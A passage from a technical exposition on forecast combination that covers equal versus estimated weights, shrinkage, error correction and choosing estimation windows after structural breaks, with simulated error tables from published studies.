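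Elliott and Liao studied real GDP forecasts from 1968 to 2019 in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were always positively correlated, usually strongly. Elliott and Liao then compared equal and estimated weights in all 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 quarters in common. Equal weights did better out of sample in about half the groups. The groups share many of the same people and quarters, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate trials, but it shows that neither method had a clear advantage, even with only two weights to estimate.

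Much of any forecaster's error comes from events that nobody foresaw. These shocks affect all the forecasts in a combination equally and don't change which weights are best, but they add noise to the record used to estimate the weights. The harder an outcome is to predict, the longer that record has to be to estimate the weights reliably.

Elliott and Liao also simulated pools in which all members were equally accurate but their errors had different correlations. The table shows MSFEs for seven members and 100 past errors. "Best subset" means averaging whichever group of three or more members had the lowest past MSFE.

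| Correlations between members' errors | Optimal weights, if known | Estimated optimal weights | Equal weights | Best subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with no negative optimal weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
| Random, with negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |
| Five of the seven are near-copies | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 |

In the first row, equal weights are within 2% of the optimum, and estimating the weights adds far more error than optimal weights could remove. Estimated weights win in the other two rows, so estimation error can't fully explain the puzzle. It explains the result only where equal weights are already nearly optimal, as they seem to be in the survey. The last row also shows that a forecaster can deal with near-copies without precise weights, because averaging a chosen subset achieves most of the improvement that optimal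 weights would.

### Rival explanations

The estimation-error explanation comes mainly from Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They used simulations and reanalyzed one of Stock and Watson's studies to argue that equal weights win because estimated weights are inaccurate in samples of ordinary size. The inverse-MSFE figures above illustrate why they advised forecasters to ignore covariances when estimating weights. They also noted that equal weights won by too little to matter in practice in the Stock and Watson example.

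Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, object that the usual derivation of optimal weights treats the weights as fixed and replaces them with estimates only after finding the best ones. They treat the weights as random from the start. If the weights are independent of the forecasts, the pool's variance rises by Var(w) times the variance of the difference between the forecasts, as calculated above. If the weights and forecasts are correlated, as they may be when both come from the same data, the pool can also be biased even when no member is, and the "optimal" pool is not guaranteed to beat its members or the equal average.

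To isolate the effect of estimating weights, Claeskens and colleagues simulated a series that depended on its last two values. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it, both with the correct coefficients. The researchers estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times. When equal weights were nearly right, estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3–4%, close to the one part in thirty given by the approximation V*/T. Inverse-variance weights raised it by about 1% at most. When one forecast was far better than the other, both kinds of estimated weights lowered the variance by around 15%. The bias was negligible throughout, so their account is better seen as a more careful derivation of Smith and Wallis's than as a rival to it.

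Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, seem to contradict both. They consider the usual two-stage procedure, in which a forecaster first fits each model separately and then estimates the weights. They show that, to a first-order approximation, all the uncertainty about the pool's performance comes from the models' estimated parameters and none from the weights.

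The contradiction comes mostly from the size of the effects being measured. The pool's MSFE is flat around the optimal weights, so a small error in the weights raises it only in proportion to the square of the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/T. But each model's parameters were estimated in the first stage to make that model accurate, not the pool. The pool's MSFE is therefore not flat around those parameters, and errors in them have an effect that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With 100 observations, 1/T is 0.01 and 1/√T is 0.1. In a large sample, then, estimating the weights adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. Even so, if estimating them raises the MSFE by 1% and the optimal weights could lower it by at most 0.3%, equal weights forecast better.

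Frazier and colleagues explain the puzzle by arguing that noise from the models' parameters hides real differences. In their simulations, tests often needed large samples to show that optimal weights were better than equal weights, even when the best weights were far from equal. This can explain why estimated weights so rarely win convincingly, but not why they clearly lose in some studies.

Their remedy is to estimate the models and the weights together, choosing every parameter to make the pool accurate. In their simulations, this removed the problem of weak tests. But if a forecaster did this with the earlier price and weather models of orders, the pool would be the single model with both variables, so the gain would come from pooling the information. She can't do the same with a survey of experts, because she can't re-estimate how the experts form their forecasts.

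Qian and colleagues think that estimation error matters, but that researchers have also been using the wrong formulas. They distinguish combining for adaptation, where one member is already about as good as any pool could be and the aim is to match it, from combining for improvement, where a good pool can beat every member. Suppose one member is the true model and the other always predicts the historical average. If the true model's variable contributes as much variance as the noise does, the equal average will have an MSFE 25% above the true model's, no matter how much data is available. But using a full regression to estimate the best weights would add estimation error in this case, with no possible improvement over the true model.

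Trying to match the best weighted average adds much more unavoidable error than trying to match the best member. With K members and T periods, the added error is proportional to log(K)/T for the best member and, when T is larger than K², to K log(1 + T/K)/T for the best weighted average. With 8 members and 100 periods, the second expression is ten times the first, though both leave out constants. Qian and colleagues therefore propose including the equal average as a candidate, alongside pools designed for each aim, and using past performance to choose among them.

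They also blame instability, which more data may not fix. In the earlier example, the members had error variances of 1 and 1.5, and the optimal weights were 0.70 and 0.30. If the two members swap error variances after a structural break, a forecaster who keeps her old weights has an expected MSFE of 1.08, even if she estimated them perfectly. That is worse than using the newly better member alone, while equal weights still give 0.93. Dropping old errors sooner would help, but it leaves fewer errors for estimating the weights.

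Qian and colleagues also give two reasons why the evidence may overstate how well equal weights perform. Researchers and professional forecasters usually discard poor models before forming a pool, so the remaining members are of similar quality, which favors equal weights. Researchers also have little reason to write about the simple average when it does badly. Qian and colleagues conclude that the simple average's reputation for robustness is partly undeserved, because adding a poor or redundant member can make it considerably worse. The results for near-copies in Elliott and Liao's simulations support this conclusion.

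A longer record would have a different effect under each explanation. If estimation error is the cause, estimated weights should gradually overtake equal weights. If the tests are too weak, a long enough evaluation should detect an advantage that estimated weights already have. If the process keeps changing, equal weights should keep winning. Small potential gains and estimation error seem enough to explain why equal weights win in surveys of economists. For models that respond differently to breaks, instability probably matters more.

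### Shrinking towards equality

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. She can take a weighted average of the two, λ/N + (1 − λ)ŵᵢ, where λ = 1 gives equal weights and λ = 0 leaves the estimates alone. With two members, the λ that minimises the expected cost is

λ* = Var(ŵ) / (Var(ŵ) + (w* − ½)²)

At the break-even point the two terms are equal, so λ* is one half, and the halfway weights add half as much to the expected MSFE as either extreme does. With error variances of 1 and 1.5 and 18 past errors, the halfway weights lower the expected MSFE from 0.931 to 0.907. With variances of 1 and 1.1 and 60 past errors, λ* is 0.85, and the gain over equal weights is less than 0.1%.

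With the right λ, shrinkage always beats both extremes. But the right λ depends on w*, which the forecaster doesn't know, so she has to estimate λ or set it by judgement. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step method from Diebold and Shin that sets some forecasts' weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equality. This resembles the best-subset average, except that the remaining weights can differ.

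In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) base their choice of λ on a condition they call the Golden Criterion. The condition is that every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, or equivalently that a column of ones is an eigenvector of the matrix. Equal weights are optimal exactly when it holds. They present the condition as missing from earlier research, but Elliott and Liao credit it to a 2016 textbook.

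Equal row sums require equal variances when there are two members, but not when there are three or more. Suppose three members have error variances of 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The covariance is 0.55 between the first and second, 0.45 between the first and third, and 0.35 between the second and third. Each row of the covariance matrix then sums to 2, so equal weights are optimal. The least accurate member gets a third of the weight because its errors covary least with the others'.

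Their method estimates optimal weights in one period and then finds the λ that would have given the lowest MSFE in the next. They tested it on 13 predictors of the return on US shares over Treasury bills, using data from 1996 to 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, the shrunken weights beat the historical average return in every sample split, with an MSFE up to 5.41% lower, even where the equal and the optimal weights both did worse than the historical average. At that horizon λ was usually close to 1. At three and six months no method was clearly best, and at one and two years other versions of the optimal weights did better. Extending the data to the end of 2024 made the gains smaller.

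The criterion identifies which pools should have equal weights, but it doesn't explain why so many pools come close to meeting it. Applying it requires the covariance matrix, and anyone who could estimate that precisely would already have good optimal weights. Testing the estimated weights on the second period is probably the useful part, because that period's data weren't used to choose them.

### Correcting the pool instead

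The airline data suggest that correcting persistent errors in a combined forecast can help more than improving its weights. In 1953 the equal-weight average was too low in March and April, by 21 and 20, and too high in every month from May to December. The correlation between one month's error and the next was about 0.54. Liu and Vasnev added half of each month's error to the following month's forecast, and the MSFE fell from 150 to 103. That 31% reduction is larger than the 20% gain from averaging the two forecasts in the first place, and perfect weights would have added only 0.1%.

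The correction overshoots when errors change direction. April's error was 20, so it raised the May forecast by 10. The pooled forecast for May was already 3 too high, so the correction changed the error from −3 to −13. Twelve months from a famous example are also weak evidence for a factor of one half. But Liu and Vasnev found that roughly the same factor was a good starting point for the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, across several periods. The benefit shrank quickly when the last known error was older, and was largely gone for forecasts four quarters ahead.

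Autocorrelated errors also explain some of the poor performance of estimated weights, because ordinary regression estimates weights inefficiently when the errors are correlated over time. Liu and Vasnev estimate the weights and the correction together using generalised least squares, which allows for the correlation. In the survey, optimal weights performed badly without the correction but were competitive with it.

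However, correction also improves the equal average, and estimated weights that are competitive with it are not necessarily better. Liu and Vasnev prove that if a forecaster could correct each pool perfectly, using the same information, every pool would produce the same forecast whatever its weights. Good corrections should therefore narrow the gap between weighting schemes, which makes the puzzle less important but does not show that estimated weights are better.

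### Learning weights from simulated series

Short track records are the main reason weights are hard to estimate, and simulation offers a way around them. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, trained a neural network on artificial series, each a weighted average of two components driven by the same shocks. One component followed an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors, and the other followed an exponential smoothing model, which tracks the series' level and trend. The network learned to forecast such series directly, without fitting the two models and then estimating weights. The researchers could generate as many training examples as they wanted, so the network didn't have to learn how to combine forecasts from one short record.

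On real data, the resulting forecasts were competitive with equal-weight pools and sometimes better. On several datasets in the Monash archive, a standard collection of time series for testing forecasts, they also beat the best results others had reported.

The method addresses two of the suspected causes, because the network learns its rule from abundant data and has no separate stage for estimating the weights. If those were the only causes of the puzzle, and if real series resembled the simulated ones, the network should regularly beat equal weights. It does so only sometimes, which suggests either that equal weights are close to optimal for many real series or that the simulations leave out something important, such as the breaks that make old weights misleading.

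## How much past data should one model use?

Structural breaks can make a model's old data misleading, as well as its old track record. A forecaster who thinks there has been a break might therefore fit the model only to the data since then. But if the break was recent, there are few observations to use, so the forecast varies a lot by chance. Including some older data biases the forecast but reduces this variation, so it can lower the mean squared forecast error.

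### The trade-off for a shift in a mean

Suppose a series scatters around a mean that has shifted once, and the forecast is the average of the latest v observations. There have been n₂ observations since the break, and λ is, as before, the size of the shift relative to the noise. A window no longer than n₂ gives an unbiased forecast. In a longer window, a share (v − n₂)/v of the observations comes from before the break, so the forecast is biased by that share of the shift, or λ(v − n₂)/v relative to the noise.

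The average of v observations also has a variance of 1/v, if the noise variance is 1. The next outcome adds its own noise, with a variance of 1, which no forecast can remove. Adding the squared bias and the two variances gives the formula in Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, for windows longer than n₂:

MSFE = 1 + λ²((v − n₂)/v)² + 1/v

For example, take 100 observations, with only the last 5 after the break.

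| Size of shift (λ) | Last 5 | Last 6 | Last 8 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.200 | 1.168 | 1.131 | 1.046 |
| 0.5 | 1.200 | 1.174 | 1.160 | 1.236 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.194 | 1.266 | 1.912 |

With a shift of 0.2, using all the data is best. With a shift of 0.5, the best window has 8 observations, 3 of them from before the break. With a shift of 1, using all the data gives very poor forecasts, but including one observation from before the break still helps slightly.

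Setting the derivative of the MSFE to zero shows that the best share of old observations in the window is 1/(2n₂λ²). For λ = 0.5 this is 0.4, which gives a window of 8.3 observations. For λ = 0.2 it is 2.5, and since a share can't exceed 1, the forecaster should use all the available data.

If n₁ is the number of observations before the break, using all the data beats using only the post-break data when

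λ² < 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

The right-hand side is also the squared standard error of the estimated shift. Using all the data therefore gives a lower MSFE when the shift is smaller than that standard error, which is 0.46 in the example. Even if the forecaster knew when the break might have happened, a 5% test would detect a shift of 0.46 only about one time in six. So she loses nothing by ignoring many of the breaks she can't detect. But the test would also miss a shift of 0.75 more often than not, and using all the data would then give an MSFE of 1.518, compared with 1.200 from the post-break data alone.

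The wholesaler has 12 months of orders since the jump. If λ is 0.5, her best window is 14 months, which gives a scaled MSFE of 1.077, compared with 1.083 for the 12 months alone, 1.104 for two years and 1.211 for ten years. If λ is 2, her best window is the 12 months alone. In both cases, adding or dropping a couple of old months matters much less than avoiding the ten-year window.

### When older data help most

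In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) extended the argument to regressions with several predictors. They proved that the best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise increases at the break.

The first two conditions follow from the formula above. With λ = 0.5, increasing the number of post-break observations from 5 to 20 reduces the best share of old data from 40% to 10%. The third holds because old observations with less noise are more informative. If the noise before the break had half its present standard deviation, the best window in the example with λ = 0.5 would grow from 8 to 9 observations, and the MSFE would fall from 1.160 to 1.123. If the old noise had twice the present variance, the best window would include no old data.

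In a regression, the bias from old data depends on the current values of the predictors as well as on how much the coefficients changed. If the effect of discounts on orders has changed but the wholesaler is forecasting a month with no discount, old data do little harm to that forecast, even if the change was large. The best share of old data also tends to rise with the number of coefficients, because estimating more coefficients requires more observations.

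These proofs assume that the predictors are unrelated to past and future errors. A model that predicts orders from last month's orders violates that assumption, so a longer window doesn't always increase its bias. Several breaks complicate things further. If orders rose from 100 to 110 and then fell back to 100, the oldest data would be more useful than the data from the middle of the record.

### Dating the break

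A forecaster rarely knows when a break happened or how large it was. The standard way to estimate the date comes from Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. For one break, the forecaster splits the record at each allowed date in turn, fits the model to each part and adds up the squared residuals. The date with the lowest total is the estimate. She can repeat this for two or more breaks, and use a statistical test or a penalty for extra breaks to decide how many to keep.

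Each part of the sample has to be long enough to fit the model, so the procedure can't find very recent breaks. A common setting requires each part to contain at least 10% of the sample. With 100 observations, the procedure can't find a break that happened 5 observations ago.

Pesaran and Pick allowed parts as short as 5% and simulated this example 10,000 times. Their results imply that when λ is 0.75, using only the data after the estimated break gives an MSFE of about 1.51, hardly better than the 1.52 from using all the data and far worse than the 1.20 from knowing the true date. With λ = 0.2, the estimated date gives about 1.20 and all the data give 1.05, so looking for a break makes the forecast worse. Even with λ = 1, the estimated date gives an MSFE of about 1.64.

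### Five ways to choose

Pesaran and Timmermann compared five methods that a forecaster could use without knowing the true break.

The simplest method is to estimate the break date and fit the model only to later data. In the trade-off method, the forecaster also estimates the break date, then estimates the coefficients and the noise variance on each side of it. The forecaster puts these estimates into the formula for the MSFE and includes the amount of pre-break data that gives the lowest value.

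Cross-validation chooses the starting date by testing candidates on past data instead of using the formula. The forecaster reserves the last quarter of the sample. For each possible starting date, she forecasts the reserved outcomes one at a time, using data from that date up to the period before the outcome. She chooses the starting date with the lowest MSFE. If she has estimated a break date, she can leave out starting dates after the break, since they would discard post-break data. Otherwise she tries every starting date that leaves a minimum estimation window.

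This is a poor guide after a very recent break. In the running example, 20 of the 25 reserved outcomes come from before the break, so the trial mostly shows which window worked then. Reserving fewer outcomes would make the trial more relevant but noisier.

The other two methods pool the forecasts from all the starting dates instead of choosing a single date. The first weights each forecast by the inverse of its MSFE on the reserved outcomes, and the second weights them equally. Both work with or without an estimated break date. Equal weights don't require reserved outcomes, so the pool can include shorter windows.

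### What the simulations found

Pesaran and Timmermann tested the methods on samples of 100 and 200 observations, with 5,000 repetitions of each design. The series depended on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.9, and on a predictor, with a coefficient of 1. Of the eight designs with at most one break, one had no break, five changed one or both coefficients, and two changed only the noise. The break came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the sample.

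The table shows MSFEs relative to using all the data, for four of the designs with 100 observations. Where there was a break, it came after observation 75.

| What changed | Post-break data, true date | Post-break data, estimated date | Trade-off, estimated date | Cross-validation, no date | Equal-weight pool, no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Predictor's coefficient, 1 to 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
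| Predictor's coefficient, 1 to 2 | 0.369 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Noise standard deviation, 1 to 4 | 1.174 | 1.207 | 1.191 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

Estimating the break date worked almost as well as knowing it when the change in the coefficient was larger. With the smaller change, errors in the estimated date removed nearly half of the possible gain, and pooling forecasts without estimating a date did better. Longer samples favoured estimating the date. With 200 observations and the smaller change after observation 150, forecasts using only data after the estimated break had a relative MSFE of 0.704, compared with 0.764 for the pooled forecasts.

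The size of a change in a coefficient is not a reliable guide to the best method. Pesaran and Timmermann also called it a small break when the coefficient on the previous value fell from 0.9 to 0.7. But with 100 observations and a break after 75, dating that break gave a relative MSFE of 0.649, compared with 0.732 for the equal-weight pool. Dropping old data helped more than it did after the "small" change in the predictor's coefficient, because this break did more damage to forecasts that used all the data.

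The trade-off method did worse than its theory suggests. When the coefficients changed, it never beat the post-break window, even when given the true break date, because it still had to estimate the size of the break. However, these designs always left at least 25 observations after the break, and old data help most when there are fewer. When only the noise changed, the trade-off method did slightly better than the post-break window in some cases, but using all the data was usually about as good or better.

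Estimating a break date and then pooling forecasts with inverse-MSFE weights was distinctly worse than the other methods when coefficients changed, because it included too many windows that began long before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann concluded that estimating the date and then cross-validating was generally more robust. But that approach did badly after late breaks. For the larger coefficient change in the table, its relative MSFE after a late break was 0.564, compared with 0.400 for the estimated post-break window.

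They also simulated two breaks, one a third of the way through the sample and one two thirds of the way through. When the predictor's coefficient rose from 0 to 1 and then to 2, using only data after the last estimated break cut the MSFE by 78% compared with using all the data. When the coefficient rose to 1 and then returned to 0, the same method cut it by only 26%, because the oldest data had become relevant again.

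Later simulations by Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah (2022), in *Forecasting under Structural Breaks Using Improved Weighted Estimation*, showed a similar pattern. The simulations had five predictors and a break after 80 of 100 observations. When each coefficient changed by 0.1, the equal-weight pool's MSFE was 6% lower than that of a forecast using only data after the estimated break date. When each changed by 1, the pool's MSFE was more than twice that of the post-break forecast.

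Their results also support the propositions about noise and the number of coefficients. With five predictors and changes of 0.1, using all the data lowered the MSFE by 6% compared with the estimated post-break window. With ten predictors, the reduction was 22%. It rose to 41% when the noise doubled at the break and fell to 11% when the noise halved.

On real data, the best window can depend on how far ahead the forecast is. Lee and colleagues used nine methods to forecast the return on US shares over Treasury bills from 1995 to 2018. Using all the data was the worst method for forecasts one quarter ahead, with a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) 35% higher than that of post-break data. It was the best method for forecasts four quarters ahead, with an MSFE 47% lower.

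All the methods so far either include an old observation in a given window or leave it out. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) instead gives the data from each period between breaks its own weight.

### Windows for a process that drifts

Many processes change gradually, so they have no break date to estimate. Suppose a mean rises by 0.01 noise standard deviations every period. The average of the last 100 observations lags far behind the mean and has an MSFE of 1.265. The average of the last 5 hardly lags, but it is noisy and has an MSFE of 1.201. The best window is 27 observations, with an MSFE of 1.057.

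*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) studies regressions whose coefficients drift smoothly. When the coefficients are estimated from the most recent R of T observations, the variance of the estimates is proportional to 1/R and their squared bias to (R/T)². The best window is therefore proportional to T^(2/3). If the same total drift were spread over eight times as many observations, the best window would be four times as long. A forecaster can't calculate the best window from this rule alone, because the constant of proportionality depends on the unknown drift.

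Their method for choosing a window starts with Bai and Perron's test for constant coefficients. If the test finds no change, the forecaster uses all the data. If it finds a change, she chooses a preliminary window by cross-validation and fits a regression whose coefficients can change linearly over that window. She uses it to estimate the coefficients at the end of the sample. She then fits the ordinary regression over many window lengths and picks the length whose forecast is closest to the forecast from those end-of-sample coefficients.

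In simulations with 100 observations and a mean that rose in a straight line, the new method's RMSFE was 0.588 times that from using all the data. Cross-validation without a break date gave a ratio of 0.599, so most of the gain came from simply shortening the window. Fitting straight-line coefficients and forecasting directly from them gave a better ratio, 0.535. But in a design with a predictor and constant coefficients, that approach's RMSFE was about 20% higher than that from using all the data, while the new method's was less than 1% higher.

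Inoue and colleagues also forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, and compared their method with a fixed window of 40 quarters. Their method often did better for output growth, with improvements of 1.3% to 7.7%, but rarely helped for inflation, especially at short horizons. They suggest this is because the coefficients were unstable in the output models but fairly stable in the inflation models. The method also did less well in the recession of 2007–2009, when an outlier may have affected the results. It is likely to work less well in models with many predictors whose coefficients drift at different speeds, because it uses the same window for every coefficient.

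### Reporting only the window that worked

Researchers often use a conventional window, such as ten years, although the choice can change their results. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that a test with one arbitrary window may miss real predictive ability, and that a researcher who tries many windows may find predictive ability that isn't there.

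Suppose the wholesaler tests ten windows against a benchmark at the 5% level, and none is really better. If the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one window appeared to beat the benchmark. Her windows overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. If she reports only the successful window, nobody can tell how many others failed.

Rossi and Inoue's solution is to evaluate the forecasts over a wide range of windows, with tests that allow for the search.

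## Does averaging over several windows beat choosing one?

Pesaran and Timmermann proposed averaging forecasts from several windows. In their simulations, this did well after small breaks and less well after large ones. Later work explains why, and shows that giving every possible window equal weight is often a poor choice.

### The method

The forecaster chooses a shortest window, a longest window and some lengths in between, all ending with the newest observation. She fits the same model on each window, makes a forecast from each fit and averages the forecasts with equal weights. With 100 observations and a shortest window of 5, she can use every length from 5 to 100, which gives 96 forecasts. The longest window is usually the whole record, but if she already uses a rolling window, she can average over the shorter windows inside it.

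The shortest window has to contain more observations than the model has coefficients. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest at least two or three times as many, because a model fitted on fewer can produce wild forecasts.

Suppose the wholesaler forecasts orders by averaging her past orders, using every window from 12 months to 120 in turn. The 109 forecasts fall from 110 with the shortest window to 101 with the longest, and their average is 102.6. That is much closer to the ten-year figure than to the past year's level, because all but one of the windows include months from before the jump.

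### Less bias, more variance

After a single shift in the mean, a window's bias grows with its share of data from before the shift. The longest window therefore has the largest bias, and averaging over windows of different lengths gives a smaller one. Pesaran and Pick prove that this holds whatever the size and date of the shift, as long as the longest window includes some data from before it.

Averaging over windows reduces the bias from a break but doesn't remove it, because all the windows that reach back past the break are biased in the same direction and their biases can't cancel. Averaging is in effect a form of discounting, since it gives recent observations more weight. With windows of 5 to 100 observations, the newest five get 16% of the total weight, compared with 5% in the all-data forecast. If only those five come from after the break, the bias falls from 95% of the shift to 84%.

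The pooled forecast also has a higher variance than the all-data forecast if the noise hasn't changed. When the noise variance is 1, the covariance between the means of two overlapping windows is 1 divided by the length of the longer one. The variance of the pooled forecast is the average of these covariances over all pairs of windows, including each window paired with itself. If the longest window has 100 observations, every covariance is at least 1/100, and most are higher. In this example, the pooled forecast has a variance of 0.018, against 0.010 for the all-data forecast.

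### What it gains and costs

Pesaran and Pick calculated the exact difference between the two forecasts for a range of breaks. The table gives MSFEs for a sample of 100 observations, 10 of them after the break, and windows of 5 to 100 observations.

| Size of shift (λ) | All 100 | Average of windows | Last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.018 | 1.100 |
| 0.2 | 1.042 | 1.038 | 1.100 |
| 0.4 | 1.140 | 1.097 | 1.100 |
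| 0.75 | 1.466 | 1.295 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 1.820 | 1.511 | 1.100 |

Averaging over several windows is a low-risk alternative to using all the data. It does worse by 0.008 of the noise variance when there is no break, but better by 0.309 when the shift is one standard deviation. The two forecasts do equally well at a shift of only 0.16 standard deviations, which is too small to detect with ten observations.

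Averaging also protects only partly against a break. At λ = 1, it removes less than half of the gap between the all-data forecast and one that uses only the last 10 observations. A forecaster who knows the break date does better without averaging if the shift is larger than about 0.41.

In the example from the previous section, only 5 of the 100 observations came after the break. The table adds window averaging and a fixed window of 10 observations to the comparison.

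| Size of shift (λ) | Last 5 | Last 10 | All 100 | Average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.200 | 1.110 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| 0.5 | 1.200 | 1.163 | 1.236 | 1.194 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.350 | 1.912 | 1.721 |

The average is as good as the all-data forecast for the smallest shift and better for the other two. But the ten-observation window, which is twice as long as it should be for a large break, beats the average for shifts of 0.5 and 1. So averaging helps when the alternative is using far too much data, but it can do worse than a single window whose length is only roughly right. Short windows look unusually good here because the model has just one coefficient. With five coefficients, the variance from a ten-observation window would be at least five times as large.

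The number of windows and the length of the shortest one matter less. With 10 observations after the break and λ = 1, the gain over using all the data is 0.337 with a shortest window of 2, 0.309 with 5 and 0.255 with 10. Using ten evenly spaced windows from 5 to 100 instead of all 96 raises the gain from 0.309 to 0.339, and the loss when there is no break from 0.008 to 0.009. The ten windows do slightly better after a break because the one window that avoids old data gets a tenth of the weight, while the six that do so in the full set share a sixteenth.

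### Against an estimated break date

In practice a forecaster has to estimate the break date, so Pesaran and Pick's simulations also compared averaging with a single window starting after the estimated break. The shortest window in the average had 2 observations. With 10 observations after the break, averaging had the lower MSFE by about 0.16 for shifts of 0.1 to 0.4 and by 0.12 for a shift of 0.75. For a shift of 1, averaging had the higher MSFE, by 0.04 with 5 observations after the break, 0.24 with 10 and 0.01 with 20.

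Averaging over windows beats a single window that starts at an estimated break date in a much wider range of cases than it beats one that starts at the true date. A break test can miss a real break, or detect one that never happened and leave only a few observations for estimating the model. Averaging avoids both errors but responds poorly to large breaks, which the test detects most reliably.

More data since the break also favours a single window. Pesaran and Pick show that in a large sample with a long post-break period, the post-break window has the lowest MSFE, and averaging it with longer windows only adds bias.

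### Several breaks and changes in noise

With several breaks, a window's bias is the sum of the shifts, each multiplied by the share of the window that precedes it. If the shifts tend to go in the same direction and their dates are spread evenly over the sample, the all-data forecast has an expected bias per break of half the average shift. Averaging over windows from 5% to 100% of the sample lowers this to about 26% of the average shift. The 2010 working paper by Pesaran and Pick gives a formula that implies a much larger reduction, but the formula multiplies the chance that a window contains a break by the bias averaged over all cases, including those where the window contains none.

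The guarantee of lower bias applies to a single break. If the mean shifts more than once, in opposite directions, averaging can increase the bias. Suppose a series has a mean of 0 for 60 observations, 1 for the next 20, and 0 again for the last 20. The all-data forecast is too high by 0.20, because a fifth of the data come from the unusual period. The average over windows of 5 to 100 observations is too high by 0.26, because about half the data in windows of around 40 observations come from that period.

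A change in the noise at the break affects the gains from averaging mostly when the noise falls. If its standard deviation rises tenfold, the gains hardly change. If it falls to a tenth of its old level, with 10 observations after the break, the gains become sensitive to the length of the shortest window. For a shift of 0.1, measured against the new noise, Pesaran and Pick find that averaging beats the all-data forecast by 0.010 with a shortest window of 5 but loses by 0.088 with a shortest window of 10.

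Medium windows are the cause. A window of 20 contains ten very noisy old observations and too few others to average out their noise, so its estimation variance is about 2.5 times the new noise variance, compared with about 0.9 times when all 100 observations are used. When the break is 20 observations old, more windows avoid the noisy period, and averaging with a shortest window of 5 gains 0.312.

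### Mixing just two windows

Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, studied combining an expanding-window forecast with a rolling-window forecast. They found that after a single break, the best combination uses all the data for the first forecast and exactly the post-break data for the second.

For a shift in a mean, this follows in a few lines. Let T be the total number of observations and s the share that came before the break. The all-data forecast has a squared bias of B = λ²s². The post-break forecast has no bias, but its variance is higher by C = 1/n₂ − 1/T. If the all-data forecast gets weight α, the mix has

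MSFE = 1 + 1/T + α²B + (1 − α)²C

There is no cross term, because the noise in the all-data mean is uncorrelated with the noise in the difference between the two means. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α* = C/(B + C) = 1/(1 + Tλ²s(1 − s))

The best mix of the two forecasts has an MSFE of 1 + 1/T + BC/(B + C). Since BC/(B + C) is smaller than both B and C, this mix always beats either forecast alone. An equal mix beats both only if B and C are within a factor of three of each other. If 5 of 100 observations come after the break, this requires a shift between 0.26 and 0.79.

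| Size of shift (λ) | Best weight on all data | Best mix | Equal mix | Best single window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.040 | 1.067 | 1.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.113 | 1.114 | 1.160 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.167 | 1.283 | 1.194 |

The best mix also beats the best single window in every row. A single window gives some old observations full weight and discards the rest, although all are equally informative about the old mean. A mix gives every old observation the same small weight. If the wholesaler's jump has λ = 0.5, the best mix puts 27% of the weight on the ten-year average and 73% on the twelve-month average. This gives a forecast of 107.6, compared with 102.6 from averaging all 109 windows.

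However, the formula needs the date and size of the break. Clark and McCracken found that estimating the size barely reduces accuracy when the date is known, and that the main difficulty is finding and dating the break. In one of their simulations, an outcome depended on its own previous value and on a predictor until both effects disappeared at observation 80. Over 20 forecasts starting at observation 101, the mix with the true date and size reduced MSFE by 14.6% relative to the expanding window, and the best single window reduced it by 12.6%. Over 40 forecasts, with everything estimated, the reductions were 7.2% and 6.9%, so mixing had almost no advantage. An arbitrary rolling window of 40 observations beat both, with a reduction of 11.1%, because its length happened to suit the break.

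### Safer mixes

Clark and McCracken also tried a mix that doesn't depend on the estimated size of a break. It treats the expanding-window coefficients as a prior and the rolling-window coefficients as new evidence, and combines them with the standard Bayesian formula. For a simple mean with 100 observations and a rolling window of 40, the all-data average gets 100/140, or 71%, of the weight.

Mixing a rolling window with the expanding window reduces both the potential loss and the potential gain from using the rolling window alone. In simulations without a break, a rolling window of 20 raised the MSFE by as much as 20%, while mixing it with the expanding window limited the increase to 0.3%. In the simulation with the break at observation 80, the mix with a 40-observation window lowered the MSFE by 4.7%, less than half the reduction from the rolling window alone. But the mix beat the expanding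 window in 95.7% of the simulated samples, compared with 83.6% for the rolling window.

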